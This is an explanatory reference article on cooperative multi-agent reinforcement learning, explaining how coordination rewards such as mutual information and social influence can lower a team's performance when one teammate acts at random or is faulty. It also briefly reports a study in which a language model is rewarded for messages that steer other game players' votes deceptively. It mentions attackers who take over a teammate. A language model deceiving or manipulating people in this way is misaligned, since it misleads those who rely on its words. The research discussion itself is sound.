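# Why rewarding coordination can harm a team of learning agents with an unreliable member

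## What does it mean for learning agents to coordinate, and what makes a teammate unreliable?

Multi-agent reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which several agents learn by trial and error in a shared environment. An agent is any program or machine that picks actions and receives rewards, such as a search drone, a traffic light or a character in a computer game. Agents with a common goal form a cooperative team. They must coordinate because the best action for one depends on what the others do, so designers often add a training incentive for agents to match, predict or influence one another. This approach assumes that every teammate is worth coordinating with, and it can lower the team's performance when one member acts at random, breaks down or deceives.

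### A row of pistons

Pistonball is a small physics game that researchers use to test cooperative teams. It is part of a software library of multi-agent environments introduced in *PettingZoo* (Terry, Black and colleagues, 2020). A ball rests on a row of upright pistons, and the team has to move it to the left wall. According to the current *Pistonball* documentation, the row has 20 pistons by default, and a game lasts at most 125 steps. At each step a piston can move up or down by 4 pixels or stay still (in another mode it can move any distance up to 4 pixels either way). The ball rolls left when the pistons on its right stand higher than those on its left, so one piston achieves little alone, and whether it should rise depends on where its neighbours stand and what they are about to do.

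No piston has a view of the whole row. Each receives an image of itself, its immediate neighbours and the space above them, and the ball may be outside that image. This is partial observation. If s is the full state of the game, with the position of the ball and of every piston, then agent i receives only

o_i = O(s, i),

the part of the state within its view. A single image does not show how fast the ball is rolling, so an agent usually keeps a history h_i of its past observations and actions. Amato (2024), in *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, warns that rules based on the latest observation alone can be arbitrarily worse than rules that use the history.

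An agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions:

π_i(a_i | h_i),

the probability that agent i takes action a_i after history h_i. A piston with the ball above its right-hand neighbour might rise with probability 0.7, stay still with probability 0.2 and sink with probability 0.1.

After every step the environment returns a reward, a number that rates what has just happened. Amato reserves the word "cooperative" for teams with a single shared reward,

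r = R(s, a),

where a is the list of all the agents' actions and every agent receives the same r. PettingZoo's documentation has a worked example. The ball began the game 300 pixels from the wall, and in one step it rolls from 180 pixels away to 175. The distance reward is 100 × 5/300, or about 1.7, and a time penalty of 0.1 brings it down to about 1.6. All 20 pistons receive that amount, including those at the far end of the row that had nothing to do with the movement. A piston that gets 1.6 for a useless twitch has no direct way of telling that the twitch was useless. Researchers call this the credit assignment problem.

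An individual reward gives each agent its own number,

r_i = R_i(s, a).

An earlier edition of PettingZoo's *Pistonball* documentation combined local and global rewards, and described the balance between them as apparently critical to learning. The local reward, given to the pistons directly below the ball, was half the distance that the ball had moved. With equal weights, a piston under the ball would receive about 2.0 for the step in the example, and a distant piston about 0.8. Konan, Seraj and Gombolay (2022), in *Iterated Reasoning with Mutual Information in Cooperative and Byzantine Decentralized Teaming*, used only individual rewards. In their version, five pistons have up to 200 steps, and only the pistons directly below the ball (three at most) receive any reward for its movement. This makes credit assignment easier but, as they acknowledge, agents that each maximise their own reward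 do not necessarily maximise the team's.

### How a policy improves

A policy usually takes the form of a neural network, and learning means changing the network's parameters, written θ. Policy gradient methods change them in the direction that raises the expected total reward J:

∇J(θ) = E[ A(h, a) · ∇ log π_θ(a | h) ].

The term ∇ log π_θ(a | h) is the change in parameters that would make the chosen action more likely, and E stands for the average over many plays. The multiplier A is the advantage, which sets the size and the sign of the change:

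A(h, a) = Q(h, a) − V(h).

Here Q is the total reward the agent can expect after taking action a, and V is the average it can expect in that situation over all the actions it might take. Suppose a piston rises half the time and sinks half the time, and the expected total reward is 12 after rising and 8 after sinking. Then V is 10 and the advantage is +2 for rising and −2 for sinking, so the update makes rising more likely and sinking less likely. The agent does not have these values in advance, so in Konan and colleagues' procedure a second network, the critic, estimates V. The advantage is then the reward just received plus the estimated value of the next situation, minus the estimated value of the present one.

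In a team, both Q and V depend on the teammates. A piston's upward move can have a positive advantage if its neighbour also rises and a negative one if its neighbour sinks. The advantages the piston learns from therefore change as its neighbour's policy changes during training.

### Measuring how far two agents depend on each other

Coupling is the strength with which one agent's behaviour depends on another's. A common measure of it is mutual information, which Konan and colleagues apply to the actions of two interacting agents:

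I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y).

X is one agent's action and Y is the other's. The entropy H(X) is the uncertainty about X in advance, and H(X|Y) is the uncertainty that remains once Y is known. Entropy is measured in bits and is given by H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x). A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit.

If two pistons can only rise or sink, and each rises half the time overall, then H(X) is 1 bit and the mutual information depends only on how often their moves agree.

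| How the two pistons move | Both rise | Both sink | One rises, one sinks | Uncertainty left about X after seeing Y | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| They always agree | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| Neither depends on the other | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| They agree 74% of the time | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.26 | 0.83 bits | 0.17 bits |

In the last row, when one piston rises, the other rises with probability 0.74. An observer who sees the first piston rise is left with −0.74 log₂ 0.74 − 0.26 log₂ 0.26 ≈ 0.32 + 0.51 = 0.83 bits of uncertainty about the second. Although the pistons agree in about three cases out of four, seeing one removes only about a sixth of the uncertainty about the other.

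Several properties of mutual information matter when it is used as a training target. It measures dependence, not sameness, so two pistons that always move in opposite directions also score 1 bit. It is symmetric, so it does not show which piston follows the other. It also does not depend on progress at the task, so two pistons that move up and down together according to the same coin tosses score 1 bit even if the ball never gets closer to the wall. A piston that never varies its action scores zero with every other piston, because there is no uncertainty about its action to remove.

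### Kinds of unreliable teammate

An unreliable teammate is any member whose actions or messages the others cannot count on, whatever the cause. Different causes affect the rest of the team quite differently.

A random teammate picks each move as if by tossing a coin, so even a neighbour with a complete record of its past moves cannot predict the next one. It is also untrainable if its policy stays fixed while the others learn, as with the piston that Konan and colleagues placed in the middle of their row.

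A teammate stuck on one action is easier to adapt to. A piston jammed at full height is an obstacle, perhaps a serious one, but it stays the same, so the others can learn to work around it.

A silent teammate stops sending messages or drops out altogether. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Multi-UAV Data Harvesting Under Variable Team Sizes* is a recent study of this case, with drones that fail mid-task.

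An honestly mistaken teammate follows a good policy but has wrong information. For example, a piston whose camera shows the ball 50 pixels too far to the left will make moves that would be sensible if the ball were there. Its neighbours may find it especially hard to judge, since its behaviour looks purposeful and may be right much of the time.

The deliberately harmful teammate chooses the actions that harm the team most, and it can behave well until a bad move would do the greatest damage. *Byzantine Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning as a Bayesian Game* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2023) shows that a most harmful policy exists against any team whose policies are fixed. Since the other agents no longer change, the attacker can treat them as part of the environment. Finding the worst attack is then an ordinary reinforcement learning problem in which the attacker's reward is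 the negative of the team's.

These distinctions matter because a team that withstands one kind of fault may not withstand another. *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Mao and colleagues, 2025) reports more than 82,000 experiments on robot hands, drone swarms, traffic lights and power-grid voltage control. The experiments disturbed either the agents' actions or their observations, using random noise or attacks, and applied the disturbance weakly to every agent or more strongly to one. Policies that held up when all the agents' actions were noisy could still fail when a single agent's observations were disturbed. However, the faults were fairly mild. Even in the stronger setting for actions, the faulty agent followed its trained policy with a weight of 80%, so the experiments are less informative about a member that has stopped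 cooperating entirely.

### Faults in training and faults in use

The timing of a fault can matter as much as its kind. If a teammate is faulty throughout training, the others learn alongside it. A piston that relies on a neighbour that acts randomly will often do worse than its own average, so the advantage will often be negative, and the policy gradient can make such reliance less likely. Whether it does depends on the training objective, especially on any extra reward for coordination.

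A teammate that becomes unreliable after training poses a different problem, because designers commonly train a team in simulation and then freeze its policies for use. *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning by Mutual Information Regularization* (2023) assumes that the fault occurs at test time, when the remaining agents' parameters no longer change. It explains that robots trained only with well-behaved partners may learn to rely on them too heavily, so that a hardware error, a takeover by an attacker or a false signal in one robot misleads the healthy ones as well. For example, a piston that has learned to rise only when its neighbour rises will wait beside a jammed one, and with its policy frozen it cannot learn to do otherwise.

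A frozen policy still maps histories to actions, so an agent can respond to signs of trouble if training taught it how. In Li and colleagues' 2023 method, for example, each agent keeps updating its estimate of which teammate is compromised, although its parameters stay fixed. Agents that keep learning during use can also adjust, but they make mistakes in the real world while doing so.

Variety in training can also help. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Multi-UAV Data Harvesting Under Variable Team Sizes* (2026), training with changing numbers of drones was enough to maintain the team's performance when drones failed mid-task. Adding failures to the training brought no consistent gain. A failure probability of 0.0005 led to longer completion times, while 0.002 gave results close to those of training without failures. The result may not carry over to a teammate that stays in the team and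 acts badly, because a missing drone sends no misleading signals.

### The Byzantine Generals Problem

Much of the vocabulary in research on unreliable teammates comes from an older problem in computer science, which Lamport, Shostak and Pease (1982) posed in *The Byzantine Generals Problem* as a story about an army. Several generals surround a city and can communicate only by messenger. A commander orders his lieutenants to attack or retreat, but some of the generals, possibly including the commander, are traitors. All loyal lieutenants must obey the same order, and if the commander is loyal, it must be the order he sent.

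Three generals cannot manage this if one of them is a traitor. Suppose a lieutenant hears "attack" from the commander, while the other lieutenant reports that the commander told him to retreat. Either the commander sent conflicting orders or the other lieutenant is lying, and the first lieutenant cannot tell which. Lamport and colleagues showed that with ordinary messages a solution exists only if more than two-thirds of the generals are loyal, so coping with m traitors takes at least 3m + 1 generals. With four generals and one traitor, the lieutenants can pass on what they heard and follow the majority. A traitor who stays silent is easier to handle, because the lieutenants can detect a missing message and retreat by default. The two-thirds limit disappears if the generals can sign their messages with signatures that no traitor can forge.

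In the strict sense, a Byzantine agent may therefore do anything, including whatever harms the team most, and the others do not know which agent it is. Papers on cooperative learning often use the word for much milder faults. Konan and colleagues present their random piston as an instance of the Byzantine Generals Problem, though it neither plans against the team nor sends conflicting messages to its neighbours. Li and colleagues' 2023 definition of a Byzantine failure covers both random actions after a hardware or software error and worst-case attacks. Lamport and colleagues' guarantee holds whatever the traitors do, but success alongside a random piston is evidence only about random pistons. A team that achieves it may still be helpless against a teammate that chooses when to do harm.

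## How do training objectives reward agents for matching, predicting or influencing one another?

A team can fail to coordinate even when every member works properly. Agents learn the task reward for a joint action only by trying it, and agents that explore separately may rarely try the right combination. *Promoting Coordination through Policy Regularization in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Roy, Barde and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with a two-agent game. Each agent chooses left or right, and the pair moves along a row of positions only if both choose the same direction. Both lose a point at every step until they reach the end. While they choose at random, they stay where they are half the time and move towards the end in only a quarter of the steps.

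Roy and colleagues then redefined the second agent's actions as agreeing or disagreeing with the first agent. Every combination of moves remained possible. But once the second agent had learned to agree, the first agent's choice alone determined the direction, and the pair learned much faster.

One existing remedy was centralised training, in which a critic receives all the agents' observations and actions during training, but each policy still uses only its own agent's observations. The critic can reinforce a good joint action once the agents have found it, but they still have to find it by chance. In Roy and colleagues' four main tests, where rewards were rare, a standard algorithm with centralised critics (MADDPG) almost never did significantly better than its counterpart, which trains each agent separately (DDPG).

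A coordination objective adds a term to what each agent maximises:

J_i = J_task + β · C_i.

J_task is the expected total task reward, C_i is a measure of coordination, and the bonus weight β sets how much coordination counts relative to the task. C_i has mainly been the agent's influence on others, the mutual information between actions, or how well teammates can predict one another.

### Rewarding influence

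In *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018) proposed rewarding agents for changing what others do. They trained groups of five agents on two games in which an agent earns 1 point for each apple it picks. In *Cleanup*, apples grow only if some agents clean a river, and an agent cannot pick apples while it is cleaning. In *Harvest*, apples grow back faster where more of them remain, so greedy picking destroys the supply. Each agent has its own reward, so these groups are not cooperative teams in Amato's sense, but every agent does better if all of them cooperate.

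Agent k's reward at each step becomes

r_k = α e_k + β c_k,

where e_k comes from the game and c_k is the influence reward. To calculate c_k, the training program looks back at the step and works out how another agent, j, would have acted if k had done something else. It takes the probabilities of j's actions given k's actual move, then repeats the calculation for the other moves k could have made, with everything else unchanged. Averaging the results, with more weight on the moves k was more likely to make, gives j's marginal policy, which is how j would act if it took no account of k. The influence reward is the gap between the two:

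c_k = Σ_{j≠k} D_KL[ p(a_j | a_k, s_j) ‖ p(a_j | s_j) ].

Here s_j is the situation as j sees it, and D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities lies from another:

D_KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(x) log₂[ p(x) / q(x) ].

It is zero when the two sets are identical. Suppose a piston rises half the time, and its neighbour rises with probability 0.9 if the piston rises and 0.3 if the piston sinks.

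| First piston's move | Neighbour rises | Neighbour sinks | Influence reward for the first piston |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rises | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.33 bits |
| Sinks | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.27 bits |
| Average of the two | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.30 bits |

When the first piston rises, the reward is 0.9 log₂(0.9/0.6) + 0.1 log₂(0.1/0.4) ≈ 0.53 − 0.20 = 0.33. The reward would be zero if the neighbour rose with probability 0.6 whatever the first piston did.

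The average of 0.30 bits is also the mutual information between the two pistons' moves. Jaques and colleagues proved that this holds in general, since

I(A_j; A_k | z) = Σ p(a_k | z) · D_KL[ p(a_j | a_k, z) ‖ p(a_j | z) ],

where z stands for the circumstances of the step. An agent that maximises influence is therefore, on average, maximising mutual information. The influence reward has a direction, however. It goes to k for a particular move, which makes it easier for k to learn which of its moves had an effect.

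The influencer receives this reward, and the follower normally receives nothing for being influenced. The one exception was the first experiment, where Jaques and colleagues also tried rewarding the follower and found that it sometimes helped. Their best setting for *Cleanup* had a single influencer among the five agents and rewarded the followers for being influenced.

The first experiment also needed access to j's policy during training, and k had to move before j. To remove these requirements, Jaques and colleagues gave each agent a model of other agents (MOA), a second network that learns to predict the others' next actions from their previous actions and the agent's own view. The agent can then estimate its own influence by running the model with moves it did not make. Influence is now measured from one step to the next, so any agent can influence any other. Because a poor model gives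 a noisy reward, an agent earned the bonus only for influencing agents it could see. Jaques and colleagues acknowledged that this could also encourage agents to stay close together.

| Training method | Group's total reward in *Cleanup* | Group's total reward in *Harvest* |
|---|---|---|
| Standard learner | 89 | 485 |
| Earlier method that penalises unequal rewards | 275 | 750 |
| Influence through actions | 190 | 1,073 |
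| Influence through messages | 166 | 951 |
| Influence estimated with an MOA | 392 | 588 |

All three forms of influence beat the standard learner in both games. None beat the earlier method in both games, but that method let agents see one another's rewards. Part of the gain came from showing agents what the others had done, since a version with that information but no influence reward also improved on the standard learner.

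Jaques and colleagues excluded from their *Harvest* scores every run in which one agent had failed to learn to pick apples. Those runs had very high total rewards because one fewer agent was depleting the supply. The published scores therefore cover only groups in which every member had learned the basic task, which limits what they show about unreliable teammates.

Influence can be useful. In one *Cleanup* run, the influencer moved only when it was going for an apple, so the others could learn from its movements about apples they could not see. In a separate test, one agent could either eat apples or first release another agent from a box. The standard learner never opened the box, while the agent with the influence reward opened it in 88% of games. But the formula rewards influence whether or not it benefits the agent or its targets, as *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex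 Behavior in Groups* (2026) notes. Jaques and colleagues themselves accepted that agents might influence one another in ways that do not help cooperation.

Jaques and colleagues argued that messages avoid this problem. In their second experiment, each agent could send a symbol to the others and earned the bonus when the symbol changed what a listener did. Listeners chose their actions for the game's reward alone, so they had no reason to react to useless messages. Agents that were more open to influence tended to earn more, with a correlation of 0.67 in *Cleanup* and 0.34 in *Harvest*. The researchers noted that the argument depends on repeated contact, because a speaker that misleads its listeners loses influence only over time. The argument also depends on listeners that can still adapt, and those with frozen policies may be unable to.

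### Rewarding mutual information between actions

Kim, Jung and colleagues (2020), in *A Maximum Mutual Information Framework for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, put mutual information directly into the team's objective, as Konan and colleagues later did in a different way with their method InfoPG. Kim and colleagues' version is

J(π) = E[ Σ_t γ^t ( r_t + α Σ_(i,j) I(a_i; a_j | s_t) ) ].

The first sum runs over the steps of the game and the second over pairs of agents. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less, and α is the bonus weight.

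There is an obstacle. If each agent chooses its action separately from the same state s, the probability of a pair of actions is just the product of the individual probabilities:

p(a_1, a_2 | s) = π_1(a_1 | s) · π_2(a_2 | s).

With separate policies, the mutual information between the agents' actions given the state is exactly zero, even if the actions always match. For example, two pistons that both rise whenever the ball is to their right will have high mutual information between their moves over a whole game. But an observer who already knows where the ball is learns nothing about one piston by watching the other, and the bonus in the formula measures only the dependence that remains once the state is known.

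Kim and colleagues therefore gave all the agents a common random signal, z, which they call a latent variable. Each policy now depends on both s and z, and the joint probability is an average over the possible signals:

p(a_1, a_2 | s) = E_z[ π_1(a_1 | s, z) · π_2(a_2 | s, z) ].

For example, let z be a fair coin toss that both pistons can see. Each piston independently rises with probability 0.9 after heads and 0.1 after tails. Averaged over both outcomes, each piston rises half the time, but they make the same move 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²). Their moves share about 0.32 bits of information, even though neither piston observes the other.

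Kim and colleagues used a signal, z, made of two to eight random numbers. They suggested giving every agent the same random number generator and starting point so that the agents could share the signal during use without communicating. But the procedure in their appendix always sets z to zero after training. With a constant signal, the agents' choices are again independent of one another once their observations are known, so any lasting benefit must come from what the policies learned during training.

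Mutual information is hard to compute directly, because it requires the true probability of one agent's action given another's. The algorithm replaces this with the estimate of a trained predictor, q, which gives a lower bound on the mutual information. Each agent then maximises

E[ Σ_t γ^t ( r_t + β H(π_i) + (β/N) Σ_{j≠i} P_ij ) ],

where N is the number of agents and β = αN. P_ij is a prediction score for a pair of agents. It adds the logarithms of two probabilities from the predictor q: that of i's action given j's, and that of j's action given i's. The entropy term H(π_i) rewards an agent for varying its actions, and P_ij rewards pairs of agents whose actions reveal each other. The two pull against each other to some extent. An agent that always makes the same move is perfectly predictable but earns nothing for variety, while one that varies its moves independently of its teammates is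 hard to predict. The bonus is highest when the agents vary their actions together.

The bonus weight, α, sets how much coordination counts relative to the task. If α is 0.1, a joint move that lowers the team's task reward by 0.05 still increases the total reward if it adds more than half a bit of mutual information, ignoring later effects. The same weight applies to every pair of agents, including pairs in which one member acts at random.

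Kim and colleagues tested values of β from 0 to 0.15 on a task where three or four two-legged robots carry a large package together. Values between 0.05 and 0.1 worked well. A better test of the prediction terms compared the full objective with an otherwise identical algorithm that rewarded only task success and varied actions. In learning curves averaged over seven runs, the full objective did better on a hunting game, a game about covering landmarks and especially the robot task. The robot task suits the method unusually well because it ends as soon as any robot falls, so no robot can succeed by ignoring the others.

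### Rewarding predictability

Roy and colleagues started from the idea that agents must be able to predict their teammates in order to coordinate with them. In their first method, TeamReg, each agent's network has extra outputs that predict its teammates' actions from its own observation. When actions are continuous, the score for agent i's prediction of agent j is the negative squared error,

J_TS(i, j) = −E[ (a_j − â_ij)² ],

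where a_j is j's action and â_ij is i's prediction of it. Agent i's full objective is

J_i = J_task + λ₁ Σ_j J_TS(i, j) + λ₂ Σ_j J_TS(j, i).

The weight λ₁ makes agent i predict its teammates better, and λ₂ makes its own actions easier for them to predict. If a piston expects its neighbour to move up by 3 pixels and the neighbour moves up by 1, the squared error is 4. Training reduces this error by lowering the piston's prediction and by pushing the neighbour's move closer to 3 pixels. Unlike Kim and colleagues' bonus, this objective has no term that rewards variety, so agents that never change their actions could score perfectly on it.

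The second method, CoachReg, trains agents to switch behaviors at the same time. Each agent has four sub-policies, which use different parts of the same network. During training, a central network called the coach receives all the agents' observations and selects one sub-policy for the whole team. Each agent learns to make the same selection from its own observations, and is penalized by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the coach's choice probabilities and its own. The coach learns to make selections that bring high rewards and that the agents can predict. After training, the agents select sub-policies without the coach.

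Roy and colleagues added both methods to MADDPG and trained each version ten times with the best settings they had found. The table shows the average total reward per agent, with the standard error.

| Task | MADDPG | With predictions only (λ₂ = 0) | With TeamReg | With CoachReg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Spread*: three agents cover three landmarks | 159 ± 6 | 183 ± 10 | 216 ± 12 | 210 ± 12 |
| *Bounce*: two agents joined by a spring bounce a ball onto a target | 4.0 ± 1.6 | 3.8 ± 1.5 | 5.8 ± 1.3 | 7.4 ± 1.2 |
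| *Chase*: two agents trap a faster prey | 834 ± 80 | 946 ± 69 | 917 ± 90 | 949 ± 54 |
| *Compromise*: two agents joined by a spring each seek their own landmark | 18.1 ± 1.1 | 12.9 ± 0.9 | 8.8 ± 0.9 | 31.1 ± 1.1 |

CoachReg performed best overall and was the only version that reliably learned to score in a football game with three attackers against a defender and a goalkeeper, although its average return there was just 0.088. On *Spread*, four sub-policies without a coach did as well as the full method (221 ± 11), so synchronised switching did not cause the gain on that task.

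TeamReg did poorly on *Compromise*, the only one of the four tasks in which the agents had separate rewards. A spring joined the two agents, so both did best by visiting the two landmarks in turn. With TeamReg, one agent often dragged the other around and collected most of the rewards. Roy and colleagues found that every case of extreme inequality came from a run with a high λ₂, the weight on being predictable. The passive agent eventually discovered its own landmark and began to pull the other way, and the dominant agent, which had never learned to compromise, then lost much of its reward. Both agents worked properly throughout, so making one agent easy to predict was enough to cause harm when its partner's interests differed from its own.

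In the revised version of the paper, Roy and colleagues also warned that agents can coordinate unproductively, and that coordination could let an attacker influence an agent by taking control of its teammate or replacing the teammate with a mock-up. They called for additional safeguards in real applications but did not test such an attack. They also gave a reason not to abandon coordination: an agent that ignores its teammates' behaviour cannot adapt when a teammate changes or a new one arrives.

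### Newer objectives

Several newer methods reward influence only when it appears to help. In *MAGIC*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe two predators chasing prey. One predator can step aside, which has little immediate effect but lets its partner reach a better position later. It can also block its partner's route, which has a large effect but makes the hunt worse. A reward for immediate influence would favour blocking.

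MAGIC uses a learned model of the game to simulate what happens after an agent's actual move and after several alternatives. The score c_i is the average difference between the resulting positions of its teammates over a number of steps. The reward is

r_i = λ · κ(A_team) · c_i,

where A_team is the team's advantage at that step, calculated from the task reward alone, and κ turns it into a number between 0 and 1. A high advantage lets most of the influence reward through and a negative one suppresses it. Yu and colleagues report average improvements over leading earlier methods of 26.9% on simple particle games and 10.1% on StarCraft battles.

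However, all the agents share the same gate, and Yu and colleagues state that it does not measure individual credit. If one agent makes an excellent move while another pushes a teammate off course, the team's advantage may still be high, in which case the disruptive agent also receives its bonus.

Yu and colleagues' StarCraft results also suggest that a coordination bonus can harm a team without faults. One comparison method, PMIC, raises the mutual information between agents when the team does well and lowers it when the team does badly. In three scenarios it won less often than a standard learner with no such bonus: 89.3% against 94.1%, 83.7% against 90.5%, and 65.8% against 71.2%. In a fourth it won more often, 61.2% against 54.8%. Yu and colleagues ran the competing method themselves, so these results may understate its performance.

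*CARGO* (Teng, Li and Huang, 2026) applies a similar approach to automated cars merging onto a busy road. It estimates how much one car's action changes another's next action and weights this by the benefit to the team. It also tries to separate influence from shared causes, since two cars may brake together because of congestion ahead. In dense simulated traffic, its rate of successful merges was 66% higher than that of the best competing method, and its crash rate was 56% lower than the lowest among the competitors. These figures are for the complete system, which also restricts unsafe policy changes, so they do not show how much the influence reward contributed.

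A more cautious option is to measure coordination without rewarding it. *Large Language Model Guided Incentive Aware Reward Design* (2026) describes a system in which a language model writes candidate reward functions for a team. The system reports the mutual information between the agents' actions to the language model, but selects the reward function on task results alone, so that agents are not rewarded for coordination for its own sake.

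Other recent methods still reward some form of connection between agents directly:

- *Topology Enhanced MARL for Multi-Agent Cooperative Decision-Making of CAVs* (2025) rewards a vehicle for interactions in which a neighbour's behaviour gives it information about its own future surroundings.
- *Learning Communication Skills in Multi-task Multi-agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) maximises the mutual information between an agent's messages and its own actions, so that teammates can tell what it will do.
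- *MIR* (2025) pays an agent when its teammates observe something new.

The same incentive can also train an agent to deceive. *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models* (2026) covers games where some players hide their roles. In one experiment, a language model plays an ally of the hidden werewolf and is rewarded when its messages steer the other players' votes towards someone else. This is the kind of influence Jaques and colleagues meant, but the players who follow the model lose.

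The table compares the main objectives, including what each takes for granted about the rest of the team.

| Objective | Who receives the bonus | For what | Assumption about teammates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social influence (Jaques and colleagues) | The influencer, and normally not the follower | Changing the probabilities of another agent's actions | They respond to useful signals and can learn to ignore the rest |
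| Maximum mutual information (Kim and colleagues) | Every agent | Varying its actions in step with its teammates' | All of them can learn to use the common signal, and depending on them helps the task |
| TeamReg (Roy and colleagues) | Every agent | Predicting teammates and being predictable to them | They share its goal and will not exploit its predictability |
| CoachReg (Roy and colleagues) | Every agent, and the coach during training | Selecting the same sub-policy as the coach | They recognise the same situations and switch when it does |
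| MAGIC (Yu and colleagues) | The agent that changes its teammates' future | Large effects at moments when the team does well | A good team result means that the effect was useful |
| CARGO (Teng and colleagues) | The influencing car | Influence weighted by its benefit to the team | A learned model can predict how they will react |
| Informative messages (*Learning Communication Skills in Multi-task Multi-agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*) | The sender | Messages that reveal its own actions | Senders go on acting as their messages indicate |
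| Mutual intrinsic reward (*MIR*) | The agent whose teammates see something new | Novelty in the teammates' observations | What is new to them is worth finding |

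## Why does a coordination reward backfire when one teammate acts at random?

Konan and colleagues warned that maximising mutual information can harm a team that has an untrainable member with a bad policy, such as a random one. A small calculation, devised for this reference and not taken from a published experiment, shows how the harm arises.

### One decision and one coin toss

An agent has to say whether a ball is to its left or its right, and the two are equally likely. Its sensor shows the correct side 90% of the time. Before it answers, the agent also sees its teammate's answer, but the teammate chooses by tossing a fair coin. The training objective is

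score = P(the answer is correct) + b · I(A; Y),

where A is the agent's answer, Y is the teammate's and b is the bonus weight. Mutual information is in bits.

An agent that follows its sensor is right 90% of the time, but its answers are independent of its teammate's coin tosses, so it earns no bonus and scores 0.9. An agent that copies its teammate is right only half the time, but its answers share one bit of information with the teammate's, so it scores 0.5 + b, where b is the weight on the bonus. When b exceeds 0.4, the best policy is therefore to ignore a good sensor and copy a coin toss. Always giving the opposite of the teammate's answer would score the same.

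A weight slightly above 0.4 causes more than occasional copying and a slight loss of accuracy. The table shows why, for an agent that copies its teammate in a randomly chosen share of cases and follows its sensor in the rest.

| Share of cases copied | Accuracy | Mutual information | Score at b = 0.3 | Score at b = 0.4 | Score at b = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.90 | 0 bits | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
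| 25% | 0.80 | 0.05 bits | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| 50% | 0.70 | 0.19 bits | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| 75% | 0.60 | 0.46 bits | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.83 |
| 100% | 0.50 | 1 bit | 0.80 | 0.90 | 1.00 |

Copying half the time loses half as much accuracy as copying always (0.2 instead of 0.4) but earns less than a fifth of the bonus, so the best row at every weight is either the first or the last.

This follows from a general property of mutual information: for a fixed distribution of Y, it is convex in the agent's policy. *Convexity and related notions*, a set of MIT lecture notes, contains a short proof. Suppose the agent picks between two rules by tossing a private coin. An observer who knows the result of that toss learns, on average, the mean of what the two rules reveal. An observer who does not know it can learn no more than that. So if the agent uses the first rule with probability θ,

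I(mixture) ≤ θ · I(rule 1) + (1 − θ) · I(rule 2).

The mixture's accuracy is exactly the average of the two accuracies. Its total score therefore cannot exceed the average of the two scores, and so cannot exceed the better one.

In *Quantization of Binary-Input Discrete Memoryless Channels*, Kurkoski and Yagi (2011) used the same property in communications engineering. They showed that when a receiver reduces a noisy signal to a few values, some non-random rule always achieves the maximum mutual information. In one example, a receiver must turn three possible outputs (0, 1 and "unreadable") into two. Always assigning the unreadable cases to the same value preserves strictly more information than splitting them evenly by coin toss.

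The remaining fixed rules combine both inputs. For example, the agent could answer "left" only when its sensor and its teammate both indicate left. It would then be right 70% of the time and share 0.31 bits with its teammate. It would need to share at least 0.5 bits to match the better of the two simple rules at any weight b. The best policy therefore switches directly from following the sensor to copying the teammate as b passes 0.4, and accuracy drops from 0.9 to 0.5.

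The threshold shows which policy is best, but training may not reach that policy. Policy gradient methods change behaviour in small steps, and the first steps towards copying lower the total reward. An agent that starts to copy in 1% of cases loses 0.004 in accuracy and gains only 0.00007 bits. At b = 0.5, training increases copying only if the agent already copies more than about half the time. Otherwise, it moves the agent back to relying on its sensor.

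The order of training can therefore matter. Jaques and colleagues raised the weight of their influence reward gradually, over 20 million to 350 million steps. A similar schedule would help in this example, because an agent that learned the task first would tend to keep following its sensor even after b passed 0.4. Likewise, an agent that already copies more than 88% of the time would learn to copy always at b = 0.2, even though following the sensor is clearly better there.

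### A fairly good teammate

A teammate might instead have its own sensor and be right 80% of the time, with errors independent of the agent's. An agent that follows its own sensor then agrees with the teammate 74% of the time (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2). It shares 0.17 bits with the teammate without copying it, and scores 0.9 + 0.17b. Copying scores 0.8 + b. The agent now switches to copying at a weight of only about 0.12, but the switch lowers its accuracy by just 0.1.

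For a teammate that is right with probability q, between 0.5 and 0.9, the threshold is

b* = (0.9 − q) / h(c), with c = 0.9q + 0.1(1 − q).

Here c is how often the two would agree if each followed its own information, and h(c) is the entropy of an event with probability c.

| How often the teammate is right | Information in its answer about the ball | Weight above which copying is best | Accuracy after copying |
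|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (coin toss) | 0 bits | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| 60% | 0.03 bits | 0.31 | 0.60 |
| 70% | 0.12 bits | 0.22 | 0.70 |
| 80% | 0.28 bits | 0.12 | 0.80 |
| 95% | 0.71 bits | Any, including zero | 0.95 |

A coordination weight that is harmless with a random teammate can still do harm with a more reliable one. At b = 0.2, the best policy ignores a teammate that acts at random but copies one that is right 80% of the time, which lowers accuracy from 0.9 to 0.8. Random teammates lower accuracy the most, but only at higher weights.

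In the last row, the teammate is more accurate than the agent's own sensor. Copying the teammate raises accuracy from 0.90 to 0.95 and earns the full one-bit bonus, so the bonus and the task favour the same policy at every bonus weight. Coordination objectives work well in this situation. But copying earns one bit in every row, whether the teammate's answer carries 0.71 bits of information about the ball or none.

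### Dependence is not usefulness

The size of the bonus depends on how much the teammate's behaviour varies. The agent's answer cannot remove more uncertainty about the teammate's answer than there was to begin with, so the mutual information cannot exceed the teammate's entropy. This limit is 1 bit for a teammate that answers by flipping a fair coin, 0.47 bits for one that answers "left" nine times out of ten wherever the ball is, and zero for one that always answers "left". For a random piston that is equally likely to rise, sink or stay still, the limit is 1.58 bits.

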